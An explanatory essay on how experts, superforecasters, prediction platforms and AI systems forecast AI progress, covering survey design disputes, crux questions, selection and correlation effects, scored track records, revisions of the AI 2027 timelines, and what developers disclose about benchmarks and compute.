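The experts disagree widely. A quarter of them gave a probability above 81% that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave a probability below 30%. Experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%.

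The standard formula for such a split is:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central estimates

Suppose one expert expects a benchmark score of 60% and another expects 80%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each expert's own variance is 100, and the variance between their two estimates is also 100. Their combined forecast therefore has a variance of 200, or a standard deviation of about 14 points. If both experts came to expect 70% but stayed equally unsure, the standard deviation would fall to 10 points.

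At LEAP's proportions, ending all disagreement in this way would leave 49% of the variance, which would narrow the combined spread by only 30% (√0.49 = 0.70). Better discussion between experts can therefore remove only part of the uncertainty, and the rest will shrink only if experts learn something that makes each of them more certain.

The experts' fields explain little of the disagreement. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. People inside the leading companies may still think differently from the other experts. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so a difference confined to them could easily disappear in the group average.

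### The panel's AGI dates

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when AGI would arrive. The superforecasters' median date was 2047, close to the experts' median of 2050. Both dates depend on the institute's demanding definition of AGI and on the assumption that it arrives before 2100. For this question, AGI counts as having arrived when most panelists agree that it has.

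The panel's forecast assumes that AGI arrives this century, but the median expert gave a 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying the panel's conditional chances by 0.8 removes that assumption.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On a straight line between the two points, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. Dropping the assumption therefore moves the median by seven or eight years, although no expert has changed their mind. The result is approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

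### The dispute over the three scenarios

LEAP's first survey described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best match for reality. On average, the experts answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. The institute initially reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

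Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that even the survey's slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The survey offers no option in which progress more or less stops. Bouchard worries that such a high starting point makes experts think of fast progress as normal. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, expected similar household robots in mid-2032, after the period the question covers.

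Connacher Murphy, one of the panel's researchers, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could still choose it. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and could have lowered the quality of the answers. Other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which surprised several readers.

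Later results support parts of both positions. METR has since measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, so the software part of the slow scenario no longer looks very ambitious, even though METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs. The measurement does not cover the household robots. Each scenario combines several abilities that may advance at different speeds, so two panelists can agree about every ability and still choose different scenarios.

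Settling the framing objection would require comparing different versions of the question to see how much the wording matters. As evidence that framing effects can be huge, Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people responded in percentages, but one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they responded in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events. Murphy considers this mainly a problem with measuring very small probabilities, which would make it less relevant to a question with three substantial options. He accepted that framing matters and said the institute was testing for it within LEAP.

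Bouchard's second and stronger objection is that the question asks for a predicted share of votes, which is not a probability. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will agree in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The true percentage will almost certainly be close to 0% or 100%, so a person who thinks an eruption 51% likely and another who thinks it 99% likely could both reasonably answer 100%.

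Even if every expert reports an average over the possible outcomes, the conversion requires further assumptions. Let *p* be the probability that progress is rapid. If 90% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario in that case and 10% would choose it otherwise, the expected share is:

0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

A predicted share of 23% then corresponds to a probability of 16%. If the panelists agreed less, with 70% choosing the rapid scenario in one case and 20% in the other, the same 23% would correspond to a probability of only 6%. The share equals the probability only if the panelists would vote unanimously in each case.

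Murphy at first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that the panel's later verdict serves as a substitute for an objective outcome. After further criticism, the institute changed its wording, and by 2 December 2025 its report stated that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority of panelists will agree.

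### Conditional questions and cruxes

A conditional question asks for the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Experts in the MIT study answered questions of this kind when they rated the same risks on the assumption that people would take cost-effective precautions. The number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, as IDM reports. The overall probability of an event *A* combines the forecasts with and without a condition *C*:

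P(*A*) = P(*A* if *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*A* if not *C*) × P(not *C*)

Researchers can use conditional questions to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would resolve much of a disagreement. For example, two forecasters might disagree about whether a model will complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2030. A possible crux is whether a model will complete week-long tasks at the same rate by the end of 2027.

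| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model completes week-long tasks by 2027 | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of month-long tasks by 2030 if it does | 75% | 65% |
| Chance of month-long tasks by 2030 if it does not | 15% | 5% |
| Overall chance of month-long tasks by 2030 | 60% | 20% |

The forecasters are 40 percentage points apart now, but they will be only 10 points apart at the end of 2027, whatever the result. They mostly agree about what the 2027 result would mean and disagree about what it will be. If each forecaster's two conditional forecasts had been nearly the same, the question would have been useless as a crux, because neither forecaster would have changed their mind.

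The calculation also shows how much each forecaster expects to learn from the 2027 result. Forecaster A expects a Brier score of 0.24 on the 2030 question today, and 0.17 after updating on that result. Forecaster B expects an improvement from 0.16 to 0.09. An organisation that can ask only a few questions could choose them by the size of this expected improvement. The large gain also depends on both people stating their conditional forecasts in advance, since it is easy afterwards to explain why an unwelcome result changes nothing.

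Conditional forecasts have two limitations. First, an organiser can score one only if its condition comes true, so a forecast that assumes an international pause in AI development will go unscored if no pause happens. Second, a conditional forecast may reflect correlation rather than causation. A forecaster might think AGI is more likely if investment doubles, partly because investors spend more when progress already looks good. Doubling investment wouldn't necessarily raise the chance of AGI by the same amount.

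### Prediction platforms

On platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, forecasters can enter a probability at any time and revise it as news arrives, so the forecasts can reflect a surprising result within hours. By comparison, LEAP surveys its members monthly, and the latest AI Impacts results took 21 months to appear. Dated forecasts can also be scored later to identify people who are consistently accurate. Murphy and colleagues at the institute use the term "superforecasters" for people with excellent records on Good Judgment Open and for those who ranked in the top 2% in an earlier tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

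Anyone can join public forecasting platforms, so they offer less control over participants' expertise than an invited panel. Participants can also often see the current group forecast before entering their own, which tends to make their forecasts more similar.

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. The price is a poor guide over decades because buyers could earn interest on their money elsewhere. At 4% interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in 20 years is worth 46 cents today. A low price for a distant AI milestone may therefore reflect the long wait as much as doubt about the technology.

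### How selection affects the answers

Early surveys suggested that forecasts might depend on which experts were asked. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence. The respondents included specialists in AGI, who might be predisposed to expect it early. Oren Etzioni surveyed Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 92.5% of those who replied said that superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. But Etzioni asked about a more advanced milestone and offered only four answers, including an open-ended "more than 25 years", so comparing the two surveys does not isolate the effect of the choice of experts.

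The Cybernews poll of October 2026 raises the same difficulty. According to Playtech, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together these groups make up 66% of the sample, while LEAP's median expert gave 2050. Cybernews used a looser definition of AGI and recruited different people, and either difference could account for much of the gap.

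People who choose to reply may also differ from those who don't, which could bias the results. The response rate of the AI Impacts survey was 21% in 2016, about 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. About 40% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that the true share would be about 20% if people with that view were three times as likely to reply as everyone else.

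Dates can shift in the same way. Suppose that half the respondents expect a milestone before a certain year, and that people with this view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Then only a third of all researchers hold this view, and the median date among all researchers is later than the survey suggests. AI Impacts found that most groups replied at similar rates in 2023. That is reassuring, but it could compare only characteristics it already knew for people who had not replied, and these did not include opinions about AI.

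Selection can also bias results in the other direction. Staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented in the fourth AI Impacts survey because, as Portfolio notes, their employers now publish less at the venues it samples from. Recruiting more of these people would add information, since they know most about unreleased models, but it could also add bias, since they may have financial or professional reasons to expect rapid progress. A balanced group is hard to obtain, however. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research used its own contacts to find 12 current and former employees of leading companies to interview, and that members of safety teams were over-represented.

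### Shared information and apparent agreement

A large group gives a reliable average only if its members make different mistakes. AI researchers read many of the same papers, follow the same benchmarks and know the results of earlier surveys, so they may make similar mistakes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The paper warns that the answers are not independent judgements, because the models probably repeat their training data, including published expert polls. Human researchers' median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey was also 10%, but this agreement adds little evidence if the models learned the number from such surveys.

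The effect on human panels can be estimated with a simple formula. If the errors of *N* equally accurate forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 339 experts, as in LEAP | 1,580 experts, as in the fourth AI Impacts survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339 | 1,580 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 |
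| 0.20 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Nobody knows the correlation between experts' forecasts of AGI, but even if it were only 0.05, more than quadrupling the number of experts would add the equivalent of only one independent opinion. Organisers would gain more by recruiting people who have different evidence, or by recording each person's forecast before showing them anyone else's.

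## What scored forecasts show about accuracy

Researchers have compared many shorter-term forecasts of AI capability with what happened. Most predict benchmark scores one to three years ahead. They come from professional forecasters, AI researchers and a detailed scenario that its writers graded themselves.

### The MATH and MMLU contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. He asked for probability distributions for the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, test language models, and the other two test computer vision. MATH is a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions.

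The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

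Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but does not explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the MATH result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026. The score in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

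Nearly all of the surprise on MATH came from one paper, which introduced a model called Minerva and appeared within about a day of the deadline. The best published score before it was about 7%, according to Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023), so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had closed a week earlier.

Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022 and did much better. The MATH result for June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he rated the Metaculus crowd's forecasts about as good as his own, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. He also checked his reasoning and found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data.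 Two questions are too few to establish skill, but this check gives some evidence that he was not just lucky.

### Experts against superforecasters

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The table gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* QuALITY is a reading comprehension test.

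| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on the AI questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the algorithm.

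The same forecasters were too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Forecasters in the institute's 2025 study of biological risk also expected a capability to arrive later than it did. Most of the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters did not expect a language model to match a team of leading virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work before 2030. Tests indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done so in April 2025, before the institute published the study, though this result concerns a written test. Theforecasters also estimated how likely a human-caused pandemic would be if a model reached this level, but nobody can yet score those forecasts.

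The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts made a similar error at the end of 2025. Its median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the forecast for 2026 missed by only about three: it amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones.

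### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about the year ahead. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
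| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench results had expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The revenue forecast was low partly because its starting value was out of date. But growth of two to three times a year from a better starting value of $6.4 billion would have given at most $19.2 billion, so correcting the starting value would have left most of the error.

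The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

Cotra forecast that AI had about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. She scored the forecasts early, with help from two AI models, in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). By 13 August AI systems had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing Pokémon at least as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. They could probably do a third, making a simple visual novel. They had arguably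 done one of the harder tasks, producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal. Nobody had seen an AI do another of the harder tasks, organising a wedding.

If Cotra's probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by December. The August count is compatible with that, although she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

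### How the AI 2027 scenario was graded

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the authors graded its predictions for 2025. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

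Seven of the 15 predictions graded in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concerned compute. To stop these from dominating, the project combined the results within each category before combining the categories. This gave 58–66%, which it summarised as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Accuracy varied widely across the scenario's components. The scenario projected that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

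The grade for AI's effect on the speed of AI research was especially low. One author explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Starting from that lower level, even growth at the predicted rate would have ended below the forecast.

They converted the pace into dates by dividing the scenario's waiting times by 0.65. The start of 2027 is 21 months after April 2025, and 21/0.65 is about 32 months, which moves that point to late 2027. The end of the scenario, 33 months after publication, moves to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

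In July 2026 they added a note that the pace was "more like 75%". The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported a new comparison that gave 70–90%. A pace of 75% moves the start of the critical period to August 2027, and 90% moves it to March 2027, before any allowance for slower inputs.

A pace below 100% of the scenario's does not by itself show that the authors were overconfident. The scenario's dates matched Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities, which would make slower progress the likely result.

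### Revisions up to November 2026

The authors' own forecasts are a better guide to what they believed. Kokotajlo's median dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The milestone being forecast also changed, so the rows are not all comparable. An "intelligence explosion" is very rapid progress once AI does AI research. The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

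| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The later dates of December 2025 came with a new model, which assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate programming. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* (一色, 2026) describes a version that put the automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates about a year and a half earlier. It now estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, and its model used those horizons to forecast when the automated coder would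 arrive.

In August the authors added two other ways of dating the milestone, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second has a simple version. If *U* is the speed-up today, *U*\* is the speed-up at the milestone, and *D* is the doubling time of *U* − 1, then:

months to wait = *D* × log₂((*U*\* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. With these estimates, the milestone is 21 months away, in May 2028. Starting from the fourfold speed-up in Anthropic's staff survey would move the date to September 2027, and starting from his rough lower bound of 1.04 would move it to spring 2030. The full model, which accounts for more factors, gave him an earlier median of November 2027. Halstead's median was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance of a date after October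 2070.

The November update followed a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

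They reached these dates partly by extending recent trends, which gave results from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and those runs had a median of February 2027. That median deserves less weight because the model had just failed to predict the speed-up used to select the runs. They have several explanations for that failure but no firm conclusion.

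The 1.7 is also an estimate, and so less certain than a benchmark score. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. If the total were 1.3 and the same share were due to AI, AI's contribution would be about 1.24, which is much closer to the August forecasts.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%. He complains that many people are updating now because they failed to update earlier on what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. The table offers some support for this. A forecaster who uses all the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, and Kokotajlo's last three all went the same way, though three revisions would do so by chance a quarter of the time.

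### Whether the errors lean one way

Steinhardt's first-year contest, the AI Digest survey and the LiveCodeBench question together produced ten group forecasts of benchmark scores. Eight were too low, although two of those were nearly exact. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, eight or more of the ten would be too low about 5% of the time.

In surveys about broader milestones, researchers have erred in both directions. Cotra reports that the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected too little progress in language and programming but too much in games and robotics. They thought AI would write simple sorting programs around 2026, but it did so in 2021. In mid-2022, researchers expected it to be years before AI could do tasks such as writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do them within months.

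The boldest predictions have usually failed. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several, including Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it rates mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but none did. These individual predictions drew attention because they were bold, so they should not be pooled with the median forecasts of large groups.

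Effects on work have tended to arrive later than test scores would suggest. In the first grading of *AI 2027*, the speed-up of AI research was among the predictions furthest behind schedule. The writer Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as quickly as people who expect AGI soon predict, but useful only as quickly as people who expect it late predict. Revenue is an exception, since even optimistic forecasters underestimated it by almost half. The speed-up of AI research may now be another. In the November update, AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of *AI 2027* if METR's estimate is right, after lagging well behind it at the start of the year. A forecaster who had assumed that the earlier lag would continue would have made the new error larger.

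### Why the record says little about calibration

Most of the questions resolved as they did because language models improved quickly after 2021, which raised scores on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad together. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would get all four wrong.

The strength of the tournament's evidence for the experts' view of AI depends on how independent its four questions were. The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters', so if the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. If they were effectively one question asked four times, the ratio would be about 3 to 1, the geometric mean of the four separate ratios. The true strength of the evidence is somewhere between the two.

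People who forecast accurately one year ahead may not do so ten years ahead. Suppose two people expect time horizons to double every four months until the end of 2028, after which one expects the doubling time to rise to eight months and the other expects no change. Their scores will be identical until then, but their forecasts for the end of 2032 will differ by a factor of 64. Accuracy on a one-year question depends mostly on extending the trend correctly, while accuracy on a ten-year question also depends on predicting whether and when the trend will change.

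So far, forecasters' short-run accuracy has shown no link to their beliefs about the long term. In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. It helps explain this result that some people with later dates expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores mean much. The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and will provide the first test of eight-year forecasts.

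### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can answer far more questions than any human panel, so using them as forecasters would allow larger samples. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) points out that an early result, in which a group of models rivalled a human crowd, rested on only 30 questions. It also found that the best models of the time still did clearly worse than expert forecasters.

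AI systems now forecast almost as accurately as the best people, and Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* describes two ways their progress could go from here. If people are already near the limit of how accurately anyone can predict world events, the systems will level off at or slightly above human accuracy. If not, they should become much more accurate than people within a year or two.

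Part of AI forecasters' skill comes from the software around the model. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026) estimates that new models add about 0.9 points a month to forecasting scores, and that good software adds roughly 8 points, as much as about nine months of new models. Useful features include searching repeatedly for information, averaging several forecasts and correcting for known overconfidence. In one tournament in autumn 2025, 86% of the winning systems combined several forecasts.

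More capable models forecast worse in some settings. In *Is Capability a Liability*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop or reverse. They gave about 30 models data from the rising phase of simulated epidemics and asked for a range of possible values up to 210 steps ahead. The rank correlation between a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its accuracy was −0.62, so more capable models tended to do worse. When the growth was linear and ended in a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61.

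The researchers found the same reversal in data on COVID-19, US house prices before the 2008 crash, hyperinflation and measles. More capable models recognised the growth and raised the upper end of their forecast range to match, but left the lower end where it was. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, but still followed the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high. Telling the models that a trend might not continue helped little. Naming the country and start date removed the problem for COVID-19 but had no effect for hyperinflation.

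Yes-or-no questions can hide this failure. Suppose two models both give an 80% chance that weekly cases will exceed 1,000, and the number turns out to be 500. Both have a Brier score of 0.64, even if one model's 90th percentile was 5,000 cases and the other's was 500,000. Merrill and colleagues therefore used a score that adds up the Brier error over every possible threshold, which penalises the second model far more. At the longest time horizon in a strategy game, more capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions but worse when scored across all thresholds.

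Time horizons and AI revenue have also been growing exponentially, and either could slow down. Merrill and colleagues did not test forecasts of AI progress, but their results are a reason to distrust the upper end of such forecasts when a language model makes them over a long range, even if the model has an excellent record on yes-or-no questions. The bias toward high forecasts would do no harm if growth continued, because those forecasts would then be more accurate.

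## What developers report about their models and research

Forecasters work mostly with what developers choose to publish. Companies announce benchmark scores for nearly every new model, but they rarely say how much compute they used to train it or which experiments failed. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish detailed figures on how much of their research is done by AI. In November of that year, OpenAI also released a measure of pretraining progress that companies usually keep secret.

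### Facts that would sharpen forecasts

If developers disclosed training compute, forecasters could work out how much progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. They could then estimate how much a slowdown in compute investment would slow progress. Costa found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems in his audit.

Outsiders sometimes try to infer what companies won't disclose. One paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, based on its performance on a test called IKP. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the paper's code and found the core idea largely sound but overstated. Among open models, whose sizes are public, test scores explained between 78% and 92% of the variation in size, depending on choices that the paper had not made clear. Even an exact parameter count would not be enough to calculate training compute, which also depends on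 the amount of training data.

OpenAI discloses more about models whose parameters it publishes than about its closed models. OpenAI's *gpt oss* describes the internal structure of one such open model in detail, including its vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, but says only that the training data contained "trillions" of tokens. For the closed models o3 and o4-mini, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquires data, because OpenAI had named only broad sources such as the public internet.

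If developers reported how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, forecasters would know which scaling law to use. Pretraining loss has been predictable across at least a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but predictions for reinforcement learning have been highly reliable only up to about a twofold increase. A company's models therefore become harder to forecast when it moves most of its compute to reinforcement learning.

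If developers reported inference budgets, it would be easier to forecast when a capability will become affordable. Two models may solve the same problem, one for $1,000 and the other for $1, and a table of scores would not show the difference.

A record of failed training runs would help forecasters estimate the chance that the next run succeeds. Suppose a company's last four models all met expectations. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives the next run a 5/6, or 83%, chance of success. If the company had also abandoned four runs without telling anyone, including those failures would lower the chance to 5/10, or 50%.

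Developers often have models internally months before releasing them, so information about those models would improve forecasts of the next public release. The amount of research that AI does matters most for forecasting how much AI progress will accelerate. For instance, the AI Futures Project's forecast of when an automated coder will arrive depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up programmers.

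### Why test conditions must accompany a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% that day with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The foundation reported both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

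The Standard score is better for comparing models, while Astra's 99.9% is closer to what the model can do with software designed for it. A forecaster who put an older model's Standard score and Astra's 99.9% on the same chart would mistake a change of harness for progress. One who saw only the 99.9% would also think the benchmark was saturated, although Astra scored less than two-thirds of the maximum on the Standard harness.

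The number of attempts matters too. Researchers often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them succeed, the usual estimate is:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* adds that sampling more randomly can lower pass@1 but raise pass@100, so the settings belong in the report too. OpenAI reported one such setting when it introduced GPT-5, saying it had tested the models at high reasoning effort, the upper bound of what a user might experience.

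Readers also need to know about ties between developers and test makers. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, did not disclose this until OpenAI announced its o3 results in December 2024. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers of earlier results could not take its funding and access into account.

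A company can also test a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The version that the public could download later ranked far lower. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but the leaderboard's operators said it should have made the difference clearer. Pimpale and colleagues based their main forecasts on ratings from this leaderboard, so an entry like this could have distorted those forecasts.

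### Proposed reporting standards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard called STREAM for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it report what a test measures, how they scored it, which version of the model they tested, how they tried to get its best performance, and how people did on the same tasks. Most of these items would be just as useful for tests of programming or mathematics.

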